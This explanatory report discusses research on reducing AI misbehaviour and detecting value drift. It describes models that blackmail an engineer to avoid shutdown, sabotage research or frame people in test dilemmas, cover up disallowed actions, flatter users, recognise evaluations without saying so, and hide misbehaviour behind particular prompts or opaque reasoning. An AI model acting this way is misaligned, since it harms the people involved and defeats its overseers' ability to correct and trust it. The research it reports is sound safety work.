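Narrow training can also spread good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model reading a company's e-mail learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that it could blackmail him over an affair. The others give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

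The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after several kinds of extra training, averaged over the three tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that avoid misbehaving | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also discuss the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
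| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training the model on thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly identical situations had surprisingly little effect. The researchers generated responses that discussed the ethics by adding instructions, such as being open about uncertainty and opposing deception, and removed those instructions before training.

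The advice data looked much less like the tests, because in these conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, whereas in the tests the model itself has to act. The most important step in making the data was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time.

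Training on dilemmas like the tests also failed to reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas before releasing it, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice did best in the audit.

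Kutasov and colleagues got a similar result by training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems behaving well. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, at least in a smaller model trained in environments aimed at harmlessness.

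The original misbehaviour probably came more from a gap in training than from drift. Nearly all the safety data for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. Misbehaviour also fell during reinforcement learning in the later experiments, when it should have risen if the rewards were causing it. The reward model Anthropic used for RLHF seems to have had the same gap. Training on examples from the dilemmas selected by its scores worked even less well than training on examples selected by a prompted judge. A proxy that works well for conversation can therefore be a poor guide to how an agent should act on what it finds in somebody's e-mail.

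OpenAI got much weaker results from stories about well-behaved AI. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used a model about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which AI systems choose to behave well, another on 230,000 in which they choose to behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning.

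On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. When they carried out tasks as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. In most chat tests, the two copies trained on documents did about equally well, and neither did worse than the third. Reading about badly behaved AI may therefore help a model simply by drawing attention to the subject. On blackmail, however, the copy trained on good behaviour did better than the one trained on bad behaviour.

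The two companies' experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. Anthropic's documents described a particular character and the reasons for its choices, and the model then had some safety training that could build on them. OpenAI left out safety training to measure the effect of the documents separately.

Current models still misbehave in serious ways. Seven months after "Teaching Claude Why", Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim to have solved the whole problem, and they do not expect their methods to prevent reward hacking if the training environments encourage it.

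### Noticing drift when the proxy score keeps rising

Developers can look for drift by having people rate responses that play no part in training. This works only if the raters consider what the proxy left out. El and Zou showed people product descriptions by the original Llama model and by the version trained on simulated customers, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. People chose the trained model's descriptions in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. But because the question was about buying, a convincing false claim would have counted in a description's favour.

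OpenAI had the same problem with an update to GPT-4o. Before the release, it gave the updated model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm this, and it released the update because the measurements looked good. It has since said that such concerns can block a release even when the measurements are good.

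Asking raters to check the facts would help, but small changes take many ratings to detect. People would have to check about 250 posts from each version of Qwen for the rise in false posts from 1.7% to 4.8% to reach two standard errors. The rise in Llama's misrepresentations from 2.28% to 2.60% would require about 19,000 pitches from each version. Random samples also tend to miss rare situations.

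Audits deal with rare situations by creating them deliberately, as Kutasov and colleagues did with blackmail. They can reveal drift that ordinary conversations would not, but they cover only situations that a person or model has thought of. In a report on AI agents that do alignment research, Anthropic acknowledges that tests such as its auditing tool Petri are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use. An audit also loses much of its value once developers train on situations like those it contains, because they can no longer tell whether a better score means that anything else has improved.

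A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They trained one model to describe that activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description, so the description had to contain real information. The method revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The descriptions can be wrong, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

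Misbehaviour may also appear only in certain contexts, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide it in this way. In the wolf experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 96% of its answers when prompted as ChatGPT but in less than 1% when prompted as Qwen. An auditor who used only the Qwen prompt would have missed its tendency to mention wolves.

Developers can also ask a model about its values at regular intervals during training and look for changes. Kutasov and colleagues did this during reinforcement learning, with questions about the constitution. Their experimental models that gave better answers to open questions about values tended to blackmail less, so a model's answers about its values are some guide to its behavior.

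A model's stated values are an imperfect sign of whether its values have changed. The models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. In the experiments on cheating, the model appeared to have accepted a new belief, but the belief did not protect it during training. A change in stated values is a good reason to investigate, but stable answers are weaker evidence that nothing has changed.

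A model's written reasoning can add to this evidence, but it is becoming harder to rely on. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that rewarding only correct final answers puts no limit on how far the reasoning can depart from ordinary language. In the paper's experiments, the reasoning drifted mainly on tasks that the starting model could not already do. Strange wording makes bad values harder to detect, though it is not itself a sign of them.

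A model could give the same answers about its values throughout training and pass every audit, yet be out of date because people have changed. These checks on the model can't show that change. To detect it, developers need new ratings from the people who use the model now, preferably after they have had time to see how its advice turned out.
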